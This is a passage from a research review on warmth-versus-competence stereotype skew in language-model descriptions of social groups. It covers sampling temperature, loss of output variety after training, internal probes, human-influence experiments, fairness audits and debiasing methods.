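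Stories by newer chatbots have a similar division of themes. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, describe the results of 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Men in the stories had plans, ambitions and futures, while women had emotions, relationships and caregiving roles. Of the findings about gender, this one seems closest to Gemini's one-sided descriptions. However, the contrast is best read as a tendency rather than a strict division, because themes are not the same as traits. A character who cries in the kitchen is emotional, which is neither warm nor competent, and a caregiver can be highly skilled.

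*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) works in the opposite direction, from trait to gender. The researchers prompted models for stories with up to six of 25 attributes that psychologists have linked to gender, such as aggressiveness and gossiping, and examined how the gender in the stories changed. Without any attributes, the models leaned strongly towards male characters.

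Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) did a similar study of 1,344 images from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The prompt "competent person" produced fewer women than men, while "warm person" and plain "person" produced more women. The women also had broader smiles and more tilted heads than the men, and their faces took up less of the picture.

Both designs can show that a model associates warmth with women and competence with men, but they can't show skew, because the researchers supplied the trait. An image generator that draws a man for "competent person" might still draw a man who looks both kind and capable when the prompt is "a man".

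### Age, disability, nationality and language

Age can change how a model treats women and men. Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical job candidates. ChatGPT presented the women as younger and less experienced than the men, and it rated older men higher even when the initial information was the same. This makes the women seem less competent, but a lack of warmth in the résumés would not be a sign of skew, because résumés are supposed to be about competence.

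In an experiment summarised by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, an AI model rated the same female faces as less competent as they aged, for both Black and White women. It rated Black women as warmest when young or old and least warm in middle age, but White women as warmest in middle age. Smiling raised ratings of both warmth and competence, a halo effect that contrasts with the trade-off between the two for Chinese regions. Whether an AI model's ratings of warmth and competence rise together therefore depends on what it is judging.

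The widest survey of groups and languages is by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, who collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as "a non-binary person", and a setting, such as a job interview. The researchers then used three language models to identify the character's other attributes, including age, education, religion and occupation. They looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

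lift = (share of stories with attribute B among those with attribute A) ÷ (share of stories with attribute B overall)

They kept a pair if its lift was at least 2 and a statistical test showed it was unlikely to be due to chance. This left 1,580 associations. A panel of 247 people in the UK judged which of these reinforced harmful stereotypes. Every model produced some that did, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash.

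Some of the associations concern groups from Ostrow and Lopez's study. All 23 models disproportionately gave nonbinary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries. "Creative" was also one of Gemini 1.5 Flash's most frequent keywords for nonbinary people, so that stereotype is neither new nor specific to Gemini. In Le Jeune and colleagues' full list of associations, 14 models linked heterosexual characters with a basic education, but human survey participants had rated heterosexual people as highly competent.

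The list also covers disability and nationality. In 21 models, retired characters were unusually likely to have a disability, and in 14 models, characters from South or Central America were unusually likely to have only a basic education. Education is somewhat related to competence, but none of the 19 attributes records whether a character is kind or trustworthy. The method also looks only for attributes that appear too often, so it could miss skew, in which a dimension appears too seldom, even if skew were present in all 650,000 stories.

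Language can strongly affect which associations appear in the stories. For a typical model, about half of the harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. Stories from English prompts linked Latin American immigrants with little education, while stories linking rural life with illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries. A few associations, such as the one between administrative support jobs and women, appeared in all ten languages.

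Ratings seem to depend less on language than stories do. When Di and colleagues repeated their trait ratings with English prompts, each model ranked the Chinese regions in much the same order, with correlations of at least 0.75, although GLM-5.2 gave lower scores in English, by 0.47 points for warmth and 0.74 for competence. Their comparison covered one set of groups and two languages, so it does not contradict the variation that Le Jeune and colleagues found in stories. The evidence of skew in Gemini 1.5 Flash comes only from English prompts, and a model might favour a different dimension in another language.

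### Has any study replicated the pattern?

None of these studies reproduces Gemini's all-or-nothing pattern. Nicolas and Caliskan's study had the best chance of finding it, because they measured how often both warmth and competence came up in models' open-ended descriptions of each group. The shares they report lean one way but are not all-or-nothing. SBERT's three-to-one ratios for surnames come closest to a skew, but they depend on a handful of words in each list.

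The 2026 studies cover much newer models, including two from the Gemini family, but their tasks supplied the traits, forced a choice or recorded other attributes. They therefore don't show whether current models describe any group as warm or as competent, but not both.

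## Why would a model settle on one dimension?

No study has established why Gemini 1.5 Flash described most groups as warm or as competent, but not both. Several explanations are plausible, and each predicts something about which models, settings and groups should show skew. A good explanation also has to account for the more mixed answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to the same questions.

### Repeating the commonest answer

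A model can turn a mild preference into a unanimous one. If 70% of people would describe a group as warm and 30% as competent, a hundred people would give a mix of answers, but a model that always gave the most likely answer would choose "warm" every time.

How far a model does this depends partly on its temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model draws answers in proportion to its own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the likelier answers. If warmth has probability p, competence has probability q and the temperature is T, then:

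share of warmth answers = p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + q^(1/T))

For a 70/30 preference, this gives the following shares.

| Temperature | Warmth answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |
| 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 100% |

Ostrow ran Gemini at a temperature of 0.9, which would hardly change a 70/30 preference for warmth over competence. A model with that preference would give warmth answers in all of ten runs only about 4% of the time. To give warmth answers in 95% of runs at this temperature, a model would need an underlying preference of about 93 to 7.

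Ostrow also found that Gemini's survey answers changed very little at other temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.2 would have made the answers visibly more uniform if the model had a 70/30 preference, but would have changed almost nothing if the preference was already 99 to 1. Sampling settings alone therefore do not explain the skew, and Gemini's preferences were probably lopsided before temperature was applied.

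The formula assumes a choice between two options, but the selection prompt offered 22 words, and temperature applies to individual words rather than to dimensions. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, seven warmth words have a probability of 10% each and a single competence word has 30%. The model then picks a warmth word 67% of the time at a temperature of 0.9 and 44% of the time at 0.5. At 0 it always picks the competence word. A model's most probable word can therefore belong to the dimension with the lower total probability.

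Models can strongly favor one answer even when their answers should vary. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) compares models' probabilities with the true odds in simple games of chance. For a coin flip, GPT-4.1's probability for the side it chose was too high by 0.50, so it gave that side almost 100%. For a die roll, the error was 0.75, so it gave about 92% to a face that should come up 17% of the time.

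Models also repeat themselves when they choose words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) examines how models use expressions of probability. It reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced only about one distinct word for every five answers, while the smaller Gemma4-8B produced about three.

Surveys show most directly how models' answers differ from a crowd's. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares answers from a large American election survey with answers that models gave while playing members of the same demographic subgroups. In 40% of the subgroups, more than 95% of the real respondents gave the same answer to a question about abortion. GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model reached that level of agreement in 80% of the subgroups. The models often chose the majority's answer but left out the minority's.

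### Loss of variety after pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers, and by rewarding good answers. This later training could explain why the model comes to favor either warmth or competence so strongly.

The loss of variety can be large. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yang and Holtzman, who estimated how many plausible next steps a model has at each point in a text. The number fell from about 12 in pretrained models to about 1.2 in models with assistant training.

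Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through the stages of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the versions saved after each stage, and tested 13 versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they collected 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

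The Think models were trained on the written reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct models on a broader range of sources. The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the pretrained model's variety each training stage removed or restored.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferred answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning (rewards) | +4 | −5 |
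| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

A third line, trained only with reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the original variety. Think and Instruct both ended with about a third of it, but they lost the rest at different stages. Karouzos and his co-authors attribute this mainly to the training data. Instruct's examples were broader, but its training also started from an early version of Think, which complicates the comparison.

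The type of variety matters for skew. The trained models used at least as many different words as before, but their answers meant nearly the same thing, as in the list "kind, gentle, caring". The loss of variety was especially large in Think for questions about values, at 78% on one such task. Some loss of variety is useful because it removes wrong answers, but a question about how society sees nonbinary people has no single correct keyword.

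Human preferences may contribute to a model settling on one dimension. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the people who compare answers for training tend to prefer the more typical one, even when both are equally correct. A model that learns from these choices will give typical answers more often, as if it were always sampled at a low temperature.

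Raising the temperature does not fully reverse this. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4 its answers became incoherent, and on three of four measures they were still less varied than those of people from the same demographic groups.

Specific training examples can also create a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. It also lists "Elara" as a typical name in stories by Gemma, Google's family of open models, and Elara was the name of the bisexual carpenter in Gemini's story. Gemini could have learned to write one-sided descriptions from a similar set of examples, but nobody outside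 Google can check this.

There are three problems with blaming this training. First, it does not always reduce variety below the human level. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that responses can also vary more than they should, depending on the model and the data.

Safety training also affects models differently. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested how well models predict people's survey answers before and after researchers removed the models' safety behaviour. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points for gpt-oss and 2.3 for Gemma 3, but hardly changed for Qwen3.5. The variance of the models' answers was between 67% and 85% of the variance of people's answers. The figure was 72% for a random forest, a statistical method with no safety training, so some of the reduced variation may come from the task of predicting a typical answer.

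GPT-3.5 Turbo is the most direct evidence that a general loss of variety is not enough to produce skew. It also had assistant training, and *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) suggests that it was worse than OpenAI's earlier models at writing in the voices of different people. Yet its descriptions of groups were more mixed than Gemini's. Differences in training data could explain this difference, as they did for Think and Instruct, but this is only a possibility.

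### More uniform descriptions of some groups

If a model has lost variety, it may have lost more for some groups than for others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*. They asked it for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American women and men, in 13 formats such as biographies and horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each combination of group and format, or 52,000 in total, and used embeddings to measure how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

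Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more similar to one another than texts about men by only 0.04. Two of the stories about African American men began with the same words, "In a world divided by prejudice", and both heroes inspired others through compassion.

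Temperature does not seem to explain why models write more uniformly about some groups, just as it does not seem to explain lopsided answers. Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, had GPT-4o mini write stories about 60 computer-generated faces at five temperatures from 0 to 2. Stories about women were more uniform than stories about men at every temperature. Stories about Black people were more uniform than stories about White people except at temperature 2, where the difference reversed. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether the choice of next word was less uncertain when six models wrote about some groups, and found that this did not explain the difference in uniformity.

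The effect may also depend heavily on the method. In *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 completed prompts with a single word or expression, so variety could be measured without embeddings. Across five studies, the differences between groups shifted with small, arbitrary changes to the prompt. The paper suggests that some earlier results may have come from the embedding models rather than the chatbots.

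Descriptions can also be uniform without being skewed. For example, 500 nearly identical stories about a kind and skilful woman would cover both warmth and competence. If uniformity caused skew, minority groups should have the most one-sided descriptions, and men and heterosexual people should have more balanced ones. But Gemini strongly favoured one dimension for men and heterosexual people too.

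Neither of the two patterns requires an insult. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the research, gives the example of stories in which GPT-4 often called Latina women passionate, vibrant and curvaceous. Repeating these words reduces many different women to one type, even though each word may sound like a compliment.

### Leaving out negative traits

Chatbots often avoid insulting social groups. If a model starts with a mixed stereotype, such as "kind but incapable", and leaves out the negative half, it describes the group only as kind.

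A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model would list 50 traits for a group if it had no reason to be polite:

| Dimension | High words | Low words |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 20 | 4 |
| Competence | 6 | 20 |

With 24 warmth words and 26 competence words, the balance is close to 0. If the model leaves out the words for low warmth and low competence, 20 warmth words and 6 competence words remain, and the balance rises to +0.54. The output now seems to focus on warmth, although the model's underlying representation of the group has not changed.

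This explanation fits Gemini's descriptions of women, which included the words about caring that people used, such as "nurturing", but left out people's criticisms, such as "weak". The selection task also excluded criticisms, because the list it gave models contained only compliments.

The ratings also show that a general preference for positive answers cannot explain why GPT-3.5's descriptions were more mixed than Gemini's. If politeness produced the skew, Gemini should have rated the groups more generously than GPT did, but GPT was at least as generous. Compared with people's ratings of the seven groups, Gemini's were higher on average by 0.43 points for warmth and 0.12 for competence, while GPT's were higher by 0.47 and 0.22. The models could still have differed in which negative words they avoided in their free descriptions. Gemini did not avoid all of them, since "confused" was one of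 its most common words for bisexual people.

Leaving out negative traits also fails to explain Gemini's one-sided descriptions of heterosexual people, whom survey participants rated high on both dimensions.

### Few contexts in the training text

A model may also learn a narrow picture of a group if its training text mentions the group in few contexts. Writers seldom mention that a character or a public figure is heterosexual, for example, because readers usually assume it. Ostrow suggests that models therefore have fewer chances to learn how people describe heterosexuals, and that this may be why the models' results for them varied between tasks.

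The words that do appear near "heterosexual" may come mostly from discussions of sexuality and family life. This could explain why Gemini's keywords included "traditional", "normal" and "family-oriented", which describe a social position more than a personality. Writers usually mention that someone is nonbinary when it is relevant, so a model may associate "nonbinary" with identity and discrimination more than with ordinary work or friendship.

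Limited text is probably not the main cause of skew, because Gemini's descriptions of women and men were among its most consistently one-sided, even though people write about both groups in a very wide range of contexts. Limited text better explains why the favoured dimension changed between tasks for nonbinary, bisexual and heterosexual people. When a model has few strong associations with a group, it may depend more on the wording of the question.

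Researchers cannot test this directly for Gemini because Google has not published its training data. For a model with public training data, they could count how often each group's name appears near warmth and competence words.

### Warmth and competence inside a model

These explanations assume different things about what a model has learned. A model might describe a group only as warm because it doesn't clearly represent the group's competence, or it might represent competence but leave it out of the description. In *SCoUT* (AAAI 2026), Wu, Li and Xue looked for both dimensions inside several open models.

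The researchers first tested behaviour by showing each model two groups at a time and asking which was warmer or more competent, rather than asking for ratings. They used 98 groups, including doctors, criminals and poor White people, and repeated each comparison ten times, varying the order of the two groups.

From these choices, the researchers estimated a position for each group on each dimension, using a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised in 1927. It assumes that each group i has a hidden score uᵢ and that judgements of the group vary around this score by an amount σᵢ. Then:

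probability of choosing group i over group j = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) ÷ √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. For example, if two groups' scores are one unit apart and each has a σ of 0.5, the model should choose the higher-scoring group about 92% of the time.

The scores predicted comparisons that the researchers had held out. When the researchers prompted the models to reason, the accuracy for the three largest models in this test was between 89.5% and 97.9%. The models also ranked the groups similarly, with average correlations of 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence. Comparisons distinguished groups that ratings in the style of *StereoMap* did not, as those ratings gave over a third of the groups the same warmth score.

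Wu and his colleagues next looked inside LLaMA 3.3 70B. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that combine information from different words in a text. For each head, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts a group's warmth or competence score from the head's activity when the model reads the group's name. Predictions from the best head for warmth had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the warmth scores, and the best head for competence reached 0.90. The top 1% of heads averaged 0.73 for warmth and 0.79 for competence.

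The highest correlations are probably somewhat inflated. A model of this size has thousands of heads, so some will correlate well by chance. Each head also outputs 128 numbers, more than the 98 groups, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns. The paper does not specify whether the researchers tested the probes on groups not used to fit them.

A separate test with words is more reassuring. It applied the same probes to adjectives that people had rated for warmth and competence, and the high-rated words got higher predicted scores on both dimensions. The difference between high and low words was 0.081 for warmth and 0.038 for competence. For groups, the difference was larger for competence (0.125) than for warmth (0.087).

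Wu and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry comes from human writing. A group's status, such as its members' typical profession, often appears alongside descriptions of their abilities, so a model can learn to connect the group's name with competence. Warmth depends more on the situation, and writers tend to express it directly with words such as "friendly". The researchers did not check this against any training text.

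Finally, they tested whether the heads affect what the model writes. They chose the heads most sensitive to a dimension and, while the model was writing, added a multiple of the probe's direction to each head's activity. For reviews of professors, they used a program that scores communal language, which is close to warmth. The average score was 57.5 without any change, rose to 86.7 when they pushed towards warmth, and fell to 40.4 when they pushed away from it. The exception was reviews of Hispanic men, where the score rose in both cases.

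For competence, the researchers give only examples. In one, a description of an intern's research talk changed from hesitant to confident. They did not measure how often this worked, or whether making a text warmer reduced how much competence it conveyed. The second measurement would have been the most useful for explaining skew.

The results suggest that a model can have information about both the warmth and the competence of the same group, and that researchers can read the two separately. A one-sided description is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information about the other dimension. Gemini's ratings also support this, since it scored every group on both. But Wu and his co-authors always named the dimension in their questions, so their study does not show why a model mentions one dimension rather than the other unprompted. They also did not test Gemini.

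### The reversal as a test

Ostrow and Lopez found that the dimension Gemini favoured changed between selection and elicitation for three of the seven groups. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the skew came from one fixed association for each group, such as nonbinary people with warmth, because Gemini would then have favoured the same dimension in every task.

Weak preferences combined with low variety could produce both the strong skew and the reversals. Suppose that a model's underlying preference for a group is 55 to 45 in favor of warmth, and that its training has the same effect as a temperature of 0.1. It would then give warmth answers 88% of the time. If a small change in the question's wording shifted the underlying preference to 45 to 55, the model would give competence answers 88% of the time.

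If this account is right, the favoured dimension should change mainly for groups that the model rates as about equally warm and competent. Gemini's average ratings allow a rough check.

| Group | Warmth minus competence | Different dimension in the two tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Lesbians | +0.05 | No |
| Gay men | +0.25 | No |
| Heterosexual people | −0.54 | Yes |
| Bisexual people | +0.55 | Yes |
| Nonbinary people | +0.59 | Yes |
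| Women | +1.01 | No |
| Men | −1.10 | No |

Women and men fit the prediction, since their differences were large and did not reverse. But the two groups with the smallest differences did not reverse either, so weak preferences alone don't explain the reversals. The open question must have affected some groups more than others. It may have prompted words about identity, such as "fluid" and "traditional", that were not on the list of traits.

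The reversals are also less certain than they appear in the table, partly because of how the researchers coded words such as "brave". If better coding removed the reversals, a fixed association would become more plausible again. The explanation that best fits the current data is that Gemini gave unusually uniform answers, and that the dimension it favoured depended on both the group and the question.

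## What should a fairness audit measure?

A fairness audit tests whether a system treats some groups worse than others. Calling a group kind is a compliment, so the case for measuring skew depends on what people infer and decide after reading praise that covers only warmth or only competence.

### What readers infer from one-sided praise

In the innuendo experiments, people who heard only that Pat was nice thought the speakers doubted Pat's competence. If readers draw the same conclusion about a whole group, the BIAS map predicts that they will help its members but also neglect them. Experiments with AI-generated content have tested related effects, but not this exact sequence.

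*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) came closest, with four experiments on 782 people. Participants looked at 24 photographs of young White women and men and chose the traits that best fitted their first impression of each. They then did the same for 24 new faces, this time with advice they believed came from an AI. Earlier volunteers had rated how strongly they linked each trait with women or men. People tend to link women with warmth and men with competence, so the stereotypical advice resembled a model's descriptions of women as kind and men as capable.

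In the first two experiments, the advice was a pair of traits. In the other two, it was a description of about 30 words that GPT-3.5 wrote based on three traits. Stereotypical advice made participants' choices more stereotypical than before, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their bias. The table gives the bias in participants' choices as a percentage of the bias in the advice.

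| Form of the advice | Stereotypical advice | Contradictory advice |
|---|---|---|
| Two traits (first experiment) | 37% | 21% |
| Two traits (second experiment) | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 description, keeping most traits word for word | 51% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 description, free wording | 51% | 40% |

Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotypical advice spreads more easily than advice that contradicts stereotypes. But the percentages measure where participants ended up, not how far they moved. Participants already leaned towards the stereotypes, so contradictory advice had to cancel that lean before it could create a bias in the other direction. In the second experiment, contradictory advice would have moved participants further than stereotypical advice did if their original lean was more than 8.5% of the bias in the advice.

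Short, inoffensive descriptions clearly changed what people thought of strangers, whichever kind of advice is stronger. The experiments do not show that readers thought less of strangers on qualities the descriptions left out, because participants chose traits from a list and the researchers scored only how typical those traits were of women or men.

Telling people about the problem may not help much when the stereotype is a compliment. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva in 2024, and ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults in 2024 and 2025. People were more likely to pick a stereotypical image when they were offered more of them. Awareness of the stereotypes led some people to correct themselves when a stereotype seemed harmful, but it did not make people less likely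 to choose images whose stereotypes seemed harmless. "Kind" and "capable" also seem harmless, but the experiments used pictures of people, not descriptions.

Other evidence suggests that brief exposure to stereotypes does little. In three studies with 1,881 participants, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025, *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*) showed people AI-generated pictures of workers in 12 occupations, such as nurses and physicists. They then measured how quickly people sorted words for women and men together with words for brilliance ("genius") or friendliness ("kindly"). This test sets a competence trait against a warmth trait. People who saw only stereotypical pictures were no more biased than people who saw pictures of objects such as books. Pictures that reversed the stereotypes lowered the bias, but an equal mix of women and men did not. The researchers suggest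 that a few minutes of stereotypical pictures cannot add much to an association that is already strong.

### What employers decide

Employers often have a person check an AI system's suggestions, and an alert checker might notice that a description leaves something out. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that such checks work. Between them, 528 people completed 1,526 hiring scenarios, reading five résumés in each and choosing three candidates to interview. The jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. All the candidates were men with similar qualifications, and their names and the societies they belonged to indicated their race.

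Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations sometimes influenced even participants who had a low opinion of them. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before reading the résumés made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes.

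A recommendation is stronger than a description, because calling someone "sincere and understanding" does not tell an employer whom to hire. But if a description doesn't mention skill, an employer who wants a skilled worker may take that as a warning, as students did when they rejected Pat, described only as "nice", for a class assignment. Word choice can also matter before the employer has any applicants to consider. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from before the AI era that gendered words in job advertisements affect who applies.

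Flattering content can also harm people who are compared with it. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports a hiring simulation with 570 people in which seeing attractive AI-generated faces lowered participants' ratings of real candidates.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that skewed descriptions cause harm, but they do not show how much. Measuring that harm would require an experiment in which employers read a model's one-sided descriptions of a group and then judge members of that group.

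### When one-sidedness is part of the meaning

Some one-sided descriptions may reflect only what a word means. Nicolas and Caliskan point out that a model has to associate "rich" and "poor" with status, so such associations are weak evidence of bias. By the same reasoning, a nurse's job is to care for people, so a description of nurses that focuses on caring is not necessarily a stereotype.

This reply explains why a description includes one dimension better than it explains why the description omits the other. Nursing also requires training and skill, so the meaning of "nurse" supports mentioning competence as much as warmth. The reply is even weaker for the groups that Ostrow and Lopez studied. The meanings of "bisexual" and "heterosexual" have nothing to do with kindness or ability, so if a model describes either group on only one dimension, the imbalance comes from somewhere else.

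An audit can allow for what a group's name means by separating groups defined by a role, such as nurses, from groups defined by characteristics such as age or sexuality. A large imbalance between warmth and competence is harder to excuse for the second kind of group.

### What existing audits cover

The best-known tests of stereotypes in language models date from 2020 to 2022. In StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, a model chooses between a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated way to complete a text. CrowS-Pairs has about 1,500 pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the score depends on which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. In BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a model reads a short passage about two people from different groups and answers a question such as which of them was bad at maths. If the passage does not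 contain the answer, the model should choose an option such as "can't be determined".

Blodgett and colleagues criticised StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in 2021 because many of the test sentences did not express a clear or relevant stereotype. Both tests, along with BBQ, have a more basic limitation for measuring skew because the researchers supply the traits. A model could make no unfounded guesses in BBQ and still describe women only as kind when a user asks an open question.

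Developers of leading models now publish system cards, long reports on a new model's abilities and risks. In one of Anthropic's recent cards, the section on bias covers political even-handedness, the BBQ benchmark and election integrity. Political even-handedness means a model discusses opposing political views with equal depth and quality. Anthropic calls this the "lens" through which it trains and evaluates Claude for bias (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025).

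Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models released in June, reports bias and integrity results similar to those of earlier Anthropic models, and very few refusals of harmless requests. These results are useful, but equal treatment of political opinions is little evidence of whether a model mentions the competence of nurses or bisexual people. BBQ covers many social groups, but only with multiple-choice questions.

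Legal audits concentrate on decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) names New York City and the European Union among the governments that have begun to regulate AI in hiring. The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruiting and evaluating candidates as high-risk, as *BiasLab* (2026) notes. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially help employers to choose candidates. For a tool that selects people, the auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity:

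impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Comparing outcomes this way can reveal large differences between groups. *BiasLab* cites a résumé-screening study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases.

Skew would affect the impact ratio only if it changed how many people the tool selected. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 women, all for customer care, and 40 of 100 men, all for engineering. The overall ratio is 1, even though the tool has sorted people by the usual stereotypes of warmth and competence. An auditor who calculated the ratio separately for each job would find the problem. But the city's categories do not include sexual orientation, so even that audit would not compare gay, bisexual and heterosexual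 candidates.

### How a good score can hide skew

Many audits rely on valence, or how positive a description is. In the invented example below, a model gets a perfect valence score while describing one group only as kind and another only as capable. Each favourable word counts as +1 and each unfavourable word as −1.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Kind, gentle, caring, sincere, friendly | Clever, efficient, decisive, skilled, capable |
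| Average valence | +1 | +1 |
| Warmth direction | +1 | Undefined |
| Competence direction | Undefined | +1 |
| Warmth share | 100% | 0% |
| Competence share | 0% | 100% |

The groups differ only in their shares of warmth and competence, but that difference is as large as possible. An auditor who measured only valence would miss it. Measuring direction would not reveal it either, because each group has a score on only one dimension, so there are no scores to compare.

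Milder cases occur in real data. In ChatGPT's lists for surnames, competence direction was 0.93 for Hispanic names and 0.88 for White names. This difference could be due to chance, so the model would pass an audit that measured only direction. But competence words made up 31% of the lists for Hispanic names and 43% for White names, a difference Nicolas and Caliskan found statistically significant.

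People's overall opinion of a group is no better at revealing that a model leaves out competence. Nicolas and Caliskan used the words in ChatGPT's lists to predict how positively Americans rated each group on a five-point scale. Their results imply that, when all the warmth words for a group were favourable, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of warmth words went with a rating about 0.08 points higher. A group that a model praised only for its warmth could therefore be rated well, and the rating would not alert an auditor to the missing competence.

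### Two debiasing methods

If an audit finds a problem, developers may try to debias the model. In 2022, two teams based debiasing methods on the stereotype content model. Earlier methods needed a separate list of stereotypes for each group, such as "secretary" for women. Warmth and competence apply to every group, so one list of traits could work for all of them.

Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, worked with BERT, an early language model from Google. They collected Reddit sentences that contained either a first name or a common word for high or low warmth or competence. They then trained the model further to make this quantity as small as possible:

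loss = 0.2 × overlap + 0.8 × change

The overlap is the sum of the squared dot products between the names' vectors and the trait words' vectors, so it falls as the names become less related to the traits. The change is how far the vectors have moved from their original positions. Including it helps preserve what the model has learned about language.

The researchers measured bias before and after, both times with names they had not used in training. A positive number in the table means the first set of names was closer to the favourable words and the second set to the unfavourable ones.

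| Names compared | Words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American and African American | Warm or cold | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| | Competent or incompetent | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| | Pleasant or unpleasant | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| European American men and Mexican American women | Warm or cold | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| | Competent or incompetent | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| | Pleasant or unpleasant | 0.17 | 0.13 |

After training, the differences in warmth and competence were too small to distinguish from zero. The model did about as well as before on three of five language tests and better on the other two. A valence test can miss bias that a competence test detects. In the first column of results, the bias for Mexican American women was only 0.17 with pleasant and unpleasant words but 0.51 with words about competence. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that the words they chose could exaggerate the bias, but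 stereotypes specific to the two groups gave a similar figure, 0.50.

Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, used older embeddings that give each word a single vector. They took 15 pairs of opposites for warmth, such as "sociable" and "unsociable", and 15 for competence, such as "able" and "unable", and subtracted the low word's vector from the high word's in each pair. They used the main patterns in these differences to find the directions from cold to warm and from incompetent to competent. They then tried several ways of removing those directions from the vocabulary's vectors.

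To test the result, the researchers ranked professions by their similarity to words for one group, such as women, and again by their similarity to words for another, such as men. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the professions came in the same order for both groups. The best version of the method raised this correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 for gender, from 0.69 to 0.96 for race and from 0.30 to 0.95 for age. Methods that used words specific to gender, race or age did only slightly better, at 0.96 to 0.99.

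The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on one standard test, where the share of word analogies that the embeddings solved fell from 39% to 29%. Removing gender, race and age separately led to a larger drop, to 25%. On a second test of bias, which also used analogies, the results for gender and age were worse after debiasing, although Omrani and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences on this test.

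### Why correcting direction may leave skew

Removing the direction from "unfriendly" to "friendly" makes a group equally close to both words, but the group may still be just as close to the topic of friendliness as before.

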